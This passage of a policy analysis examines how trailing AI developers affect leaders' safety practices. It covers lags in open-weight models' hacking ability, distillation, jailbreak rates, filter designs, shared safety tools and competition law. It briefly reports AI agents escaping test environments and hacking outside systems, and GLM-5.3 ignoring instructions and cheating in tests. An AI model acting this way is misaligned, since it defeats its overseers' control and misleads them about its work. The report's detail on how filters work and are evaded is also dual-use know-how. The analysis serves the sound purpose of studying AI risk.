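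The same rivalry affects other limits, because a leading developer that refuses a customer has reason to expect that another will accept. Axios reports that after the Pentagon cut its use of Claude over Anthropic's restrictions, OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use.

### DeepSeek and the other challengers

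DeepSeek gave the leading developers their biggest surprise when it released its R1 model in January 2025. Their immediate public reactions were about speed and trade policy. Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. Amodei argued in an essay that DeepSeek's low costs roughly fitted the existing trend and called for stronger controls on exports of AI chips to China.

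Altman's reaction is the best evidence that a challenger put pressure on a leader's safety work, though it is indirect: earlier releases can leave less time for testing. The reports of shorter reviews at OpenAI describe a trend since GPT-4, which came out almost two years before R1, so DeepSeek may have made the problem worse but can't have started it.

OpenAI added its competitor clause 12 weeks after DeepSeek released R1. When it explained the update to its framework, it mentioned a "growing number of labs" and "continual frontier AI proliferation", which could easily include DeepSeek. But it didn't name DeepSeek, and it used these points to argue that developers should share their safety work. It also said that its own most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe biological or cyber risks, even without safeguards, so R1 was very unlikely to have met the clause's conditions.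 If DeepSeek influenced the clause, it probably did so by making it easier to imagine a careless rival in the future.

Google published version 2.0 of its framework about two weeks after R1, and that version already allowed for lower security if other widely available models had similar abilities. Two weeks is a short time to rewrite a company policy, so Google had probably settled on the idea earlier. The industry was certainly discussing it by June, when the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body set up by leading AI companies, published its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The forum compared measuring a new model's risk against a fixed point in the past with measuring it against what other models have already made possible. It said fixed standards give clear benchmarks but could handicap development, depending on what other companies do.

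There is even less evidence that xAI or later Chinese models pushed the leading developers to lower their standards. None of the four companies cited either when explaining its changes. OpenAI and Anthropic also maintained strong safeguards during 2026, while Grok's were failing FAR.AI's tests and Chinese companies were publishing the weights of increasingly capable models. If weak safeguards at challengers quickly caused the leaders to weaken their own, it should have happened during that period.

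Challengers could matter more if the leaders try to slow down together. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that this support is conditional on several well-funded companies, including some in China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. No company offered to stop first. A Chinese developer that trails the leaders could therefore prevent such a pause by refusing to join.

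## Does defection matter for catastrophic risk if the developer is behind the frontier?

A careless developer that trails the leaders can still add a good deal to the risk of misuse, because a criminal needs only a model that is good enough for the crime. It probably adds less to the risk of losing control of AI, where the most capable models are the main danger. Almost all the measurements behind this answer concern hacking, but for biological weapons the answer rests much more on argument.

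### The case that it matters little

Dangerous abilities usually appear first in the leading developers' models. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI describes the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, as a step up from earlier frontier models.

The three leaders are also the most likely to notice a new danger, since they all publish tests for it and most challengers don't. Their warning gives everyone else time to prepare. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, mainly trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical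 software before attackers had a comparable model.

Defenders may keep an advantage even after a follower matches the leaders' earlier capabilities, because the leaders will have advanced further by then. For example, a security company with this month's best model would face attackers whose model matches one from six months ago. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh similarly assume that only the most advanced firm's technology creates danger.

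All this depends on the lag being long enough for defenders to act, and on the danger fading once they have acted.

### How far behind are the challengers?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in scores was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a longer lag in hacking, placing Z.ai's GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier.

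Z.ai's previous model showed the opposite pattern, lagging less in hacking than in general ability. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), likens the June model to a six-month-old OpenAI model in general ability and to a four-month-old Anthropic model in hacking. The British figures, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also vary with the type of hacking.

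| Source | What the tests measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Separate hacking skills | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

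A lag in general ability is a poor guide to the lag in a dangerous skill. A developer can train hard for one ability, as Z.ai did with exercises in finding software flaws, and come much closer to the leaders in that ability than in others. It can also look closer than it is if it trains on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones.

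The lag in hacking seems to have shrunk. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It warned that its tests covered only hacking, so they don't measure how far behind the challengers are in biology.

The answer also depends on when we start counting the lag. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and six months after Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models. The six months become nearly eight if we count to the autumn, when Anthropic said GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos. The four-month figure matters most to defenders outside Anthropic, because they could start preparing only when they learned of the model.

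### What the tests of Kimi K3 covered

In July 2026, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 a week after its release and days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests.

ExploitBench contains 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful attack it can, and it earns credit for each milestone on the way to full control. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and the leading US models, which the testers didn't name, averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never achieved full control, so all of its credit came from earlier milestones.

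The other test simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the most capable closed models did so in six or seven. The test had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this result applies to small, poorly protected organisations.

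UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary, and their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the US models' external safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Criminals would normally face those safeguards, while Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap between Kimi K3 and the US models in what a criminal could actually use was therefore smaller than the scores suggest.

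A model that scores far below the frontier can also be only a short time behind it. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, scored 40.7% on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier tests, only about 8 points above Kimi K3. The comparison is rough, because GLM-5.2's score differed by 3 points between the two reports. Five weeks after the joint assessment, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was much better at building exploits.

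### Copying a leader's answers

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. A developer sends many questions to a leader's model, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves much of the trial and error. A leader's model might need thousands of attempts in training before it can reliably solve a hard programming problem, but the developer copying it gets a worked solution with one request.

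A developer that trains its model on a leader's answers does not automatically copy the leader's safeguards. The leader's filters and monitoring stay on its own servers. Trained refusals can carry over, but only if the copier asks the leader's model harmful questions and trains its own model on the refusals. A developer that mainly wants a more capable model has little reason to do that.

A leader's safeguards limit what others can copy. If Claude refuses to write an attack, nobody can train on the attack it would have written. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at building exploits. A copier may pick up general programming skill but fall behind in whatever the leader's filters block. However, it can add the missing skill through its own later training, which is how GLM-5.3 improved at hacking.

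It is hard to tell how much distillation has shortened the lag, because developers rarely disclose all their training data. In one known example, Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5, though this was one challenger learning from another. Cornelißen asks how a model as small as GLM-5.3 could match the leading public American models, and thinks the simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at its work. If so, blocking distillation would slow Z.ai only a little.

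Distillation also requires access to the model being copied. Few people could have distilled Anthropic's Mythos-class models while the company kept them from general release, so the delay may have slowed followers as well as giving defenders a head start.

### Why a weaker model can be enough for misuse

Someone attacking a hospital's network needs a model that can beat the hospital's defences. If a poorly guarded model can do so, the existence of better models doesn't help the hospital.

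Results from the simulated network show that a lag behind the frontier may do little to protect a weak target. At those success rates, an attacker would need about one and a half attempts per success with the best closed models and ten with Kimi K3. AISI estimated that one attempt with GLM-5.2 cost about $46. If Kimi K3 cost the same, ten attempts would cost about $460, which would hardly deter a criminal gang.

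Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal hacking economy, so a model that helps with many ordinary tasks could transform that economy without being the best at the hardest one. Saxe imagines criminals managing teams of AI agents through each stage of a break-in. If they used an open-weight model, no developer could see what they were doing or close their accounts.

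According to CAISI, GLM-5.2 refused most requests that had an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten exploit-building tasks without one. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models, though less often than other Chinese ones. An attacker can remove the remaining refusals. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of doing this to GLM-5.3 at about $1,200, lower than the $4,400 that the House committees reported.

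A downloaded model can also become more dangerous over time. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge researcher whom Hall interviewed, says much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which can turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on its own. People can keep improving that software for years after the developer publishes the weights.

Time to prepare probably helps least against biological weapons. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes far longer than the measured lags behind the frontier in hacking ability. An attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill, which a model can't supply by itself. But if a model did remove the last obstacle, six months' warning would give a country little time to protect its population.

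### What GLM-5.3 added

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other models and tools already make possible. GLM-5.3 is a useful example because a stronger, guarded model, Mythos Preview, already existed. Anthropic tested the two against each other, and Vonk gives the main figures. In 410 attempts on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview built 56 complete exploits and GLM-5.3 built 50. On a second test, which used other open-source software, the rates were 6% for Mythos Preview and 4% for GLM-5.3, while GLM-5.2 scored zero.

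| Model | Complete exploits on ExploitBench | Could a criminal easily use this ability? |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | None in the joint government tests | Yes, but it had little to offer for this task |
| Mythos Preview | 13.7% of attempts | No, access was limited |
| GLM-5.3 | 12.2% of attempts | Yes, anyone could download it |

For misuse, it is better to compare GLM-5.3 with the models a criminal could already use than with the best model in existence, because this measures what the attacker gained. GLM-5.3 added nothing beyond the best model, since Mythos Preview was slightly better, but a criminal couldn't easily use Mythos Preview. Compared with GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 raised the success rate available to that criminal from about zero to 12%.

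Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and never worked on the guarded Claude models they tested. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in this conclusion. Tests by the security firm Irregular provide some outside support. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result for an openly available model in the firm's tests.

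GLM-5.3 would have added less risk if attackers already had another weakly guarded model with the same skill. xAI's Grok 4.5 was easy to jailbreak for help with cyberattacks, so the risk GLM-5.3 added depends partly on how well Grok 4.5 could build exploits. For the same reason, now that GLM-5.3 is available, another open-weight model at its level would add very little risk, even if its developer did no safety work.

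Defenders also benefited. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai launched a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated, pointing out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

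### Did defenders get enough time?

Defenders had just under five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The time was useful, because they found 10,000 vulnerabilities, but users aren't protected from a flaw until the software's maker has fixed it and they have installed the fix.

Mozilla publishes the code for some security fixes to its Firefox browser before it sends the update to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to identify the flaws these fixes repaired. The model then built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A victim only had to open a web page for an attacker to read files on their computer.

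Attackers can also use each published fix to learn where to look, which is a serious problem for the argument about preparation time. Mozilla could reduce the danger by shipping fixes sooner, but organisations that take months to install updates would remain exposed, however early the leaders had warned them.

The record of actual harm gives the other side more support. In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April. When he wrote, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence of much change. After a rush of serious vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October", Lambert largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) but admitted to being nervous. He also stressed that an exploit is only one stage of an attack.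 With the Firefox flaw, for instance, a hacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

More disclosures can mean that defenders are finding more flaws, so Black October doesn't show that open-weight models caused more damage. A quiet month or two doesn't show that these models are safe either, since victims often discover break-ins late. Attackers have begun to use such tools. In August, before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Axios reported that the security firm Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. So far, the evidence fits a steady worsening better than a sudden catastrophe.

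### Loss of control

Criminals can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so a developer behind the frontier can increase the risk of misuse by defecting. Its defection probably matters less for the risk of a model escaping its developer's control, because the first model able to escape and do lasting damage will most likely belong to a leader. Leaders' models have already caused the best-known incidents. According to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic has also disclosed cases of agents escaping their test environments and hacking outside systems.

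Challengers' models can misbehave in similar ways. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in Irregular's tests, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that it sometimes cheated to get correct answers. These were controlled tests, and cheating in them takes far less capability than overpowering a developer would.

Whether a trailing developer adds much to this risk depends on what a runaway model would need to do. A model half a year behind would probably fail if it had to outwit the best AI systems working for defenders. But if it only had to copy itself widely and damage poorly protected systems, it could become dangerous at the same level of ability as the leader's model did, only later.

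Suppose five followers reach that level and each has a 3% chance of a disaster (an invented figure). If the chances are independent, the total risk is about 14%. If all five learn from the leaders' experience and take better precautions, and each chance falls to 1%, the total is about 5%. Lessons from the frontier help only if the followers apply them, and defection means that some won't.

Open weights make a loss of control harder to stop, because the developer can't shut down a misbehaving copy on someone else's computer. Open models may also get less official scrutiny beforehand. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of hacking risk cover certain closed models and apparently no open ones so far.

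### Overtaking the leaders, or giving them a reason to relax

A challenger can overtake the leaders in one dangerous skill while remaining behind in others. According to Axios, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, higher than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It still trailed both at building exploits.

The case for ignoring a careless developer would be much weaker if it reached a new dangerous capability before the leaders, because defenders would have had no time to prepare. A pause by the leaders makes this more likely. Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models for four months, which is also the average lag behind the frontier in general ability. If all the leaders had stopped their research for that long, the best challengers might have caught up. A challenger that relied on distillation would find it harder to move ahead of the leaders, because it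 would have no better model to copy.

Challengers can also add to the danger by giving leaders a reason to weaken their own safeguards, and how much they add depends on how far behind they are. Google's policy makes allowance for rivals' weaker safeguards, but a challenger six months behind could justify weaker protection only on Google models about as capable as its own, not on Google's newest ones. A challenger could more easily release Anthropic from its promise to delay, which doesn't apply if even one close rival is careless. The shorter the lag, the more challengers could count as close.

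## Does sharing safety tools make challengers more likely to comply?

Shared safety tools can help a challenger that wants to comply but lacks the money, staff or experience, but they do much less when a developer could already comply and has decided not to. Lack of knowledge is probably not xAI's main obstacle to better safeguards, because Grok 4.5 failed in July 2026 against attacks that other companies had already explained how to stop.

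### What sharing can remove

Sharing safety tools reduces some of the burdens of following a safety norm much more than others. A filter that blocks questions about weapons is a good example, because the leaders have published information about some of its burdens.

| Part of the cost | What sharing can do | What the challenger still pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Remove most of it | Reproducing the published work |
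| Engineering | Supply models, software and test questions | Fitting the filter to its own model and keeping up with new attacks |
| Running costs | Make each check cheaper | Computing power for every request |
| Delay | Shorten the work before testing | Testing each new model |
| Refused customers | Reduce mistaken refusals | Losing customers who want what the rules forbid |

Research can greatly lower running costs. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but they also added 23.7% to computing costs and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

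*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic reduced the computation its filters need. The first system checked requests and answers separately, so an attacker could disguise an answer that made sense only alongside the question. A filter that read both together was harder to fool but used 50% more computation. The team then had a small filter check everything and pass only about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one. They also added a probe, a simple calculation that detects signs of harmful content in the numbers the model already computes as it writes its answer.

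Together, the later changes cut the overhead by a factor of 40. Increasing the 23.7% overhead by half gives about 36%, and dividing that by 40 gives 0.9%, which matches Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%. The new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, or one in 2,000.

A challenger can copy this design without repeating the research, but it can't install Anthropic's filter, because Anthropic built the larger filters from its own Claude Haiku models and a probe works only on the model it was trained for. The challenger would also have to test its version. Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, that would cost about $170,000, which is little for a company training frontier models, though finding enough skilled testers may be harder.

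Other published figures are higher. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the filters account for close to 5% of the cost of running some Anthropic models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that checking content against the company's safety policies used as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches. OpenAI often starts with strict rules and heavy checking, then adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

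These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI's safeguards are less efficient. Anthropic's 1% figure is for Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model. A separate filter of the same size would make up a larger share of the cost of running a cheap model, so challengers that compete on price may have more to save by leaving it out.

The average refusal rate also doesn't show which customers are refused most often. A biotechnology company asks far more questions that resemble dangerous ones than a typical customer does, so it probably gets far more of the mistaken refusals that SecureBio found. Better filters can reduce these mistakes, but an AI company that wants to block more dangerous questions will usually block more innocent ones too.

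Sharing safety tools helps least with delay, because a follower still has to test its own model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives another reason why delay matters. It models a single regulated lab that has to take extra computing power for safety research from customers or from capability research. When a lot of safety progress happens without the lab's own resources, extra safety research achieves relatively little, and slowing down becomes a better way to reduce the danger.

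A challenger that receives free safety research from the leaders may be in a similar position. The easiest way for it to reduce the danger may be to wait for more of that research, but a company trying to catch up is very reluctant to wait.

### What developers share now

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of free, open-weight safety classifiers. A developer gives the model a written policy and some content to check, and the model reasons about whether the content breaks the policy. The developer can change the policy without training a new classifier.

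This removes some of the engineering work, but the developer still has to write the policy. For biological weapons, that takes experts who know which details are dangerous. OpenAI warns that the models can be slow and expensive to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better on complex risks. OpenAI tested the models early on with companies such as Discord, a chat platform, so the release was aimed at least partly at businesses that moderate what their users post.

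Governments and industry groups share methods too. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* explains how to test safeguards against misuse, and the institute also gives away Inspect, its software for testing models. The Frontier Model Forum has published a report on the safeguards developers use and how they assess them. But *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between companies. A challenger can therefore study the published advice and still not know how good its safeguards have to be.

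Some information is too sensitive to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that all the Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses, threats and new capabilities. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the members in late 2025 as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was the only challenger among them, so a warning about a new jailbreak could reach the companies with the strongest safeguards but not xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer.

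Companies outside the Frontier Model Forum can use its public work. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a way to score a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works, and how easy it is to find and use. A small company could use the scores to decide which weakness to fix first. An agreed scale might have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was. The forum hasn't yet established whether different people give the same jailbreak similar scores, and it is taking comments until 21 December 2026.

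Developers can also test one another's models, which can reveal problems that a company's own staff overlook. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal tests on the other's models, but both companies were leaders, not challengers. Felstead also points out that they tested only models that were already public, so the exercise couldn't stop a dangerous release.

### Have challengers used these tools?

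xAI has at least joined a group that shares them. Basenor's *xAI Joins Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026), a post on a shop's blog, reports that xAI was one of about 35 founding partners of the alliance on 27 July, along with Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and Cisco. The alliance plans to build and share open safety tools. Membership is weak evidence of use, and the post is a weak source.

xAI's use of MASK, the honesty test, is more informative. Other researchers had already published the test, which made it easier for xAI to set its short-lived limit on dishonesty but didn't make xAI keep it.

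Thinking Machines and Z.ai are more encouraging examples. Thinking Machines used outside testers for Inkling, and Z.ai worked with Concordia AI on a risk framework. A new or fast-growing developer is likely to lack such expertise. Neither case proves that outside help made the company more cautious, since a company that seeks advice on safety probably already cares about it.

Filters don't protect downloaded copies, so open-weight developers would benefit most from methods applied before release, such as stress tests and ways to remove dangerous material from training data.

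### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards offers a way to tell whether developers that don't comply with safety norms are unable or unwilling to. It was published in July 2026 with the results of FAR.AI's jailbreak tests. To meet it, a model must reliably withstand a set of common jailbreaks, alone and in combination, when they are used to seek help with cyberattacks or weapons capable of mass killing. The set includes more than 60 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources.

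Timm and colleagues say that a developer can meet the standard with publicly described defences that several frontier developers already use. They recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, filtering requests and answers separately, and training the model to put its developer's instructions above a user's. They also recommend testing combinations of attacks, because a model may resist each attack alone but fail against several together.

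If a developer's model fails such a test, the cost of discovering a defence can't be the reason. Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both failed, although Anthropic had first described its filters about 17 months earlier and the much cheaper version about six months earlier. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes, "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology."

That goes a little too far, because a company can know about a defence before it has built one. The strongest safeguards took more than a year to develop, so a small company that started in January 2026 might reasonably not have finished by July.

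This excuse is weak for Google, which has ample money and staff. It is also fairly weak for xAI, which strengthened its safeguards in biology between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 but not in other areas. The company may have started with the most dangerous subject and planned to do the rest later, but the gap still looks more like a result of its priorities than of a missing method.

FAR.AI gave the affected companies an unredacted report so that they could fix the weaknesses. Repeating the same attacks on their next models would test whether the report helped. A large improvement would suggest that xAI and Google had lacked information about their weaknesses, though they could also have been responding to bad publicity.

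A standard can also influence developers who are unwilling to comply, if somebody enforces it. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI. Such a rule would give developers a reason to use safety tools, and it would be easier to accept if the tools were cheaper.

Without a rule, even a developer that already has filters may remove them. Amodei notes that nothing requires companies to keep their classifiers, and he worries about a prisoner's dilemma in which they drop them to save money. Filters that cost less to run weaken that temptation. A company that spent $1 billion a year running its models would save $237 million by removing filters with Anthropic's original overhead, but only about $10 million by removing the newer kind.

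Even a small saving can make skipping safety worthwhile if nobody punishes the company. In the worked example of a challenger with little to lose, copying a leader's methods removed most of the gain from skipping safety, but the remaining gain was still just above the expected loss. A modest fine or a few lost contracts would then change the challenger's decision.

### Could cheaper safety lead to more speed?

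A company that saves money on safety might spend it on going faster. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a related question, with developers buying computing power and dividing it between safety and performance. Better performance makes a developer more likely to win, and spending more on safety makes it less likely to cause a disaster. Systems that perform better may also be harder to make safe.

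Cheaper computing power lets a developer put more of it into both safety and performance. Whether this makes the world safer depends on a number, θ (theta), that measures how quickly safety gets harder as performance improves. If safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, cheaper computing power makes the world less safe whenever θ is above 1.

If a developer with a 10% chance of causing a disaster quadruples both kinds of spending, that chance rises to about 18% when θ is 2 and falls to about 7% when θ is 0.5.

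Helping only one developer is also risky. Jensen and colleagues find that:

- A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to be careful.
- A small subsidy to one developer can make a disaster more likely.
- When safety gets much harder as performance improves, helping the more productive developer is better than helping the one behind, because bringing them closer together makes both cut corners. If safety gets harder still, helping neither is best.
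- If only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, helping a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rival is better than helping the rival. If it is only somewhat more serious, helping it often makes things worse.

These results come from solving the model numerically for many sets of values, so they aren't proofs. They are still a good reason not to give a challenger cheap computing power and hope the challenger will use it for safety. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that offer a discount only to developers that commit to a certain level of safety.

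Unlike computing power, a filter or a test doesn't directly help a developer train a stronger model. Jensen and colleagues don't report what happens when safety work becomes more effective, but their formulas allow a rough calculation. Suppose two identical developers each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the harm to each from a disaster would equal the value of winning, and θ is 0.5. If shared tools made safety work twice as effective, each developer would spend about 30% less on safety and 24% more on performance, and its chance of causing a disaster would fall to 6.5%. With unchanged spending, the chance would fall to 5.3%.

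In this example, the developers use part of the saving to go faster, but both end up safer. However, the model keeps the number of developers fixed. If free tools also made it easier for new companies to enter the race, the extra competition could cancel some of the benefit.

### Tools that help rivals or attackers

Some safety methods also make a model more capable or more useful. For example, training a model to follow its developer's instructions makes it harder to misuse but also easier to sell. Tests of hacking skill can also be used to train that skill. Gan notes that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, so a rule requiring a company to spend more on safety may be hard to enforce. Leaders that want to help challengers with safety without speeding up their progress should therefore start with filters and tests of safeguards, which add little to a model's abilities.

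Publishing a defence can also help attackers. If anyone can download a filter, a criminal can practise against it in private until an attack works. If many companies use the same filter, that attack may work on all their models. Anthropic avoids much of this problem by publishing its design and keeping the trained filters to itself. FAR.AI leaves the details of successful jailbreaks out of its public report but offers them on request to developers, government bodies and established security researchers. That seems better for challengers than the Frontier Model Forum's arrangement, because challengers can ask without being members.

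### Limits from competition law

American competition law makes some kinds of cooperation risky. Courts almost automatically treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output as illegal. They judge most other agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harm to it.

Felstead thinks joint testing and sharing incident reports would probably survive a legal challenge. An agreement to pause development is much riskier, because a court could see it as a restriction on output. A company may pause on its own or because a law requires it, but a contract between rivals to pause together could break the law. The same problem could arise if rivals all promised to stop whenever a shared auditor found one company's model dangerous.

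Uncertainty about competition law can discourage even lawful cooperation. In December 2024, the two federal competition agencies withdrew the guidelines that had explained how they assessed agreements between competitors. Felstead proposes new guidelines, or an exemption like the one Congress created in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. Guidelines alone wouldn't remove the legal risk, since private companies and individuals can also sue.

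Competition law seems to have complicated sharing among the leaders without preventing it. The Frontier Model Forum began in July 2023 with a mandate to arrange information sharing, but it announced the agreement 20 months later, after working with its members' lawyers on what the agreement should cover. Publishing a filter design or a set of test questions should raise far less concern, because a company can do it without an agreement with its rivals.
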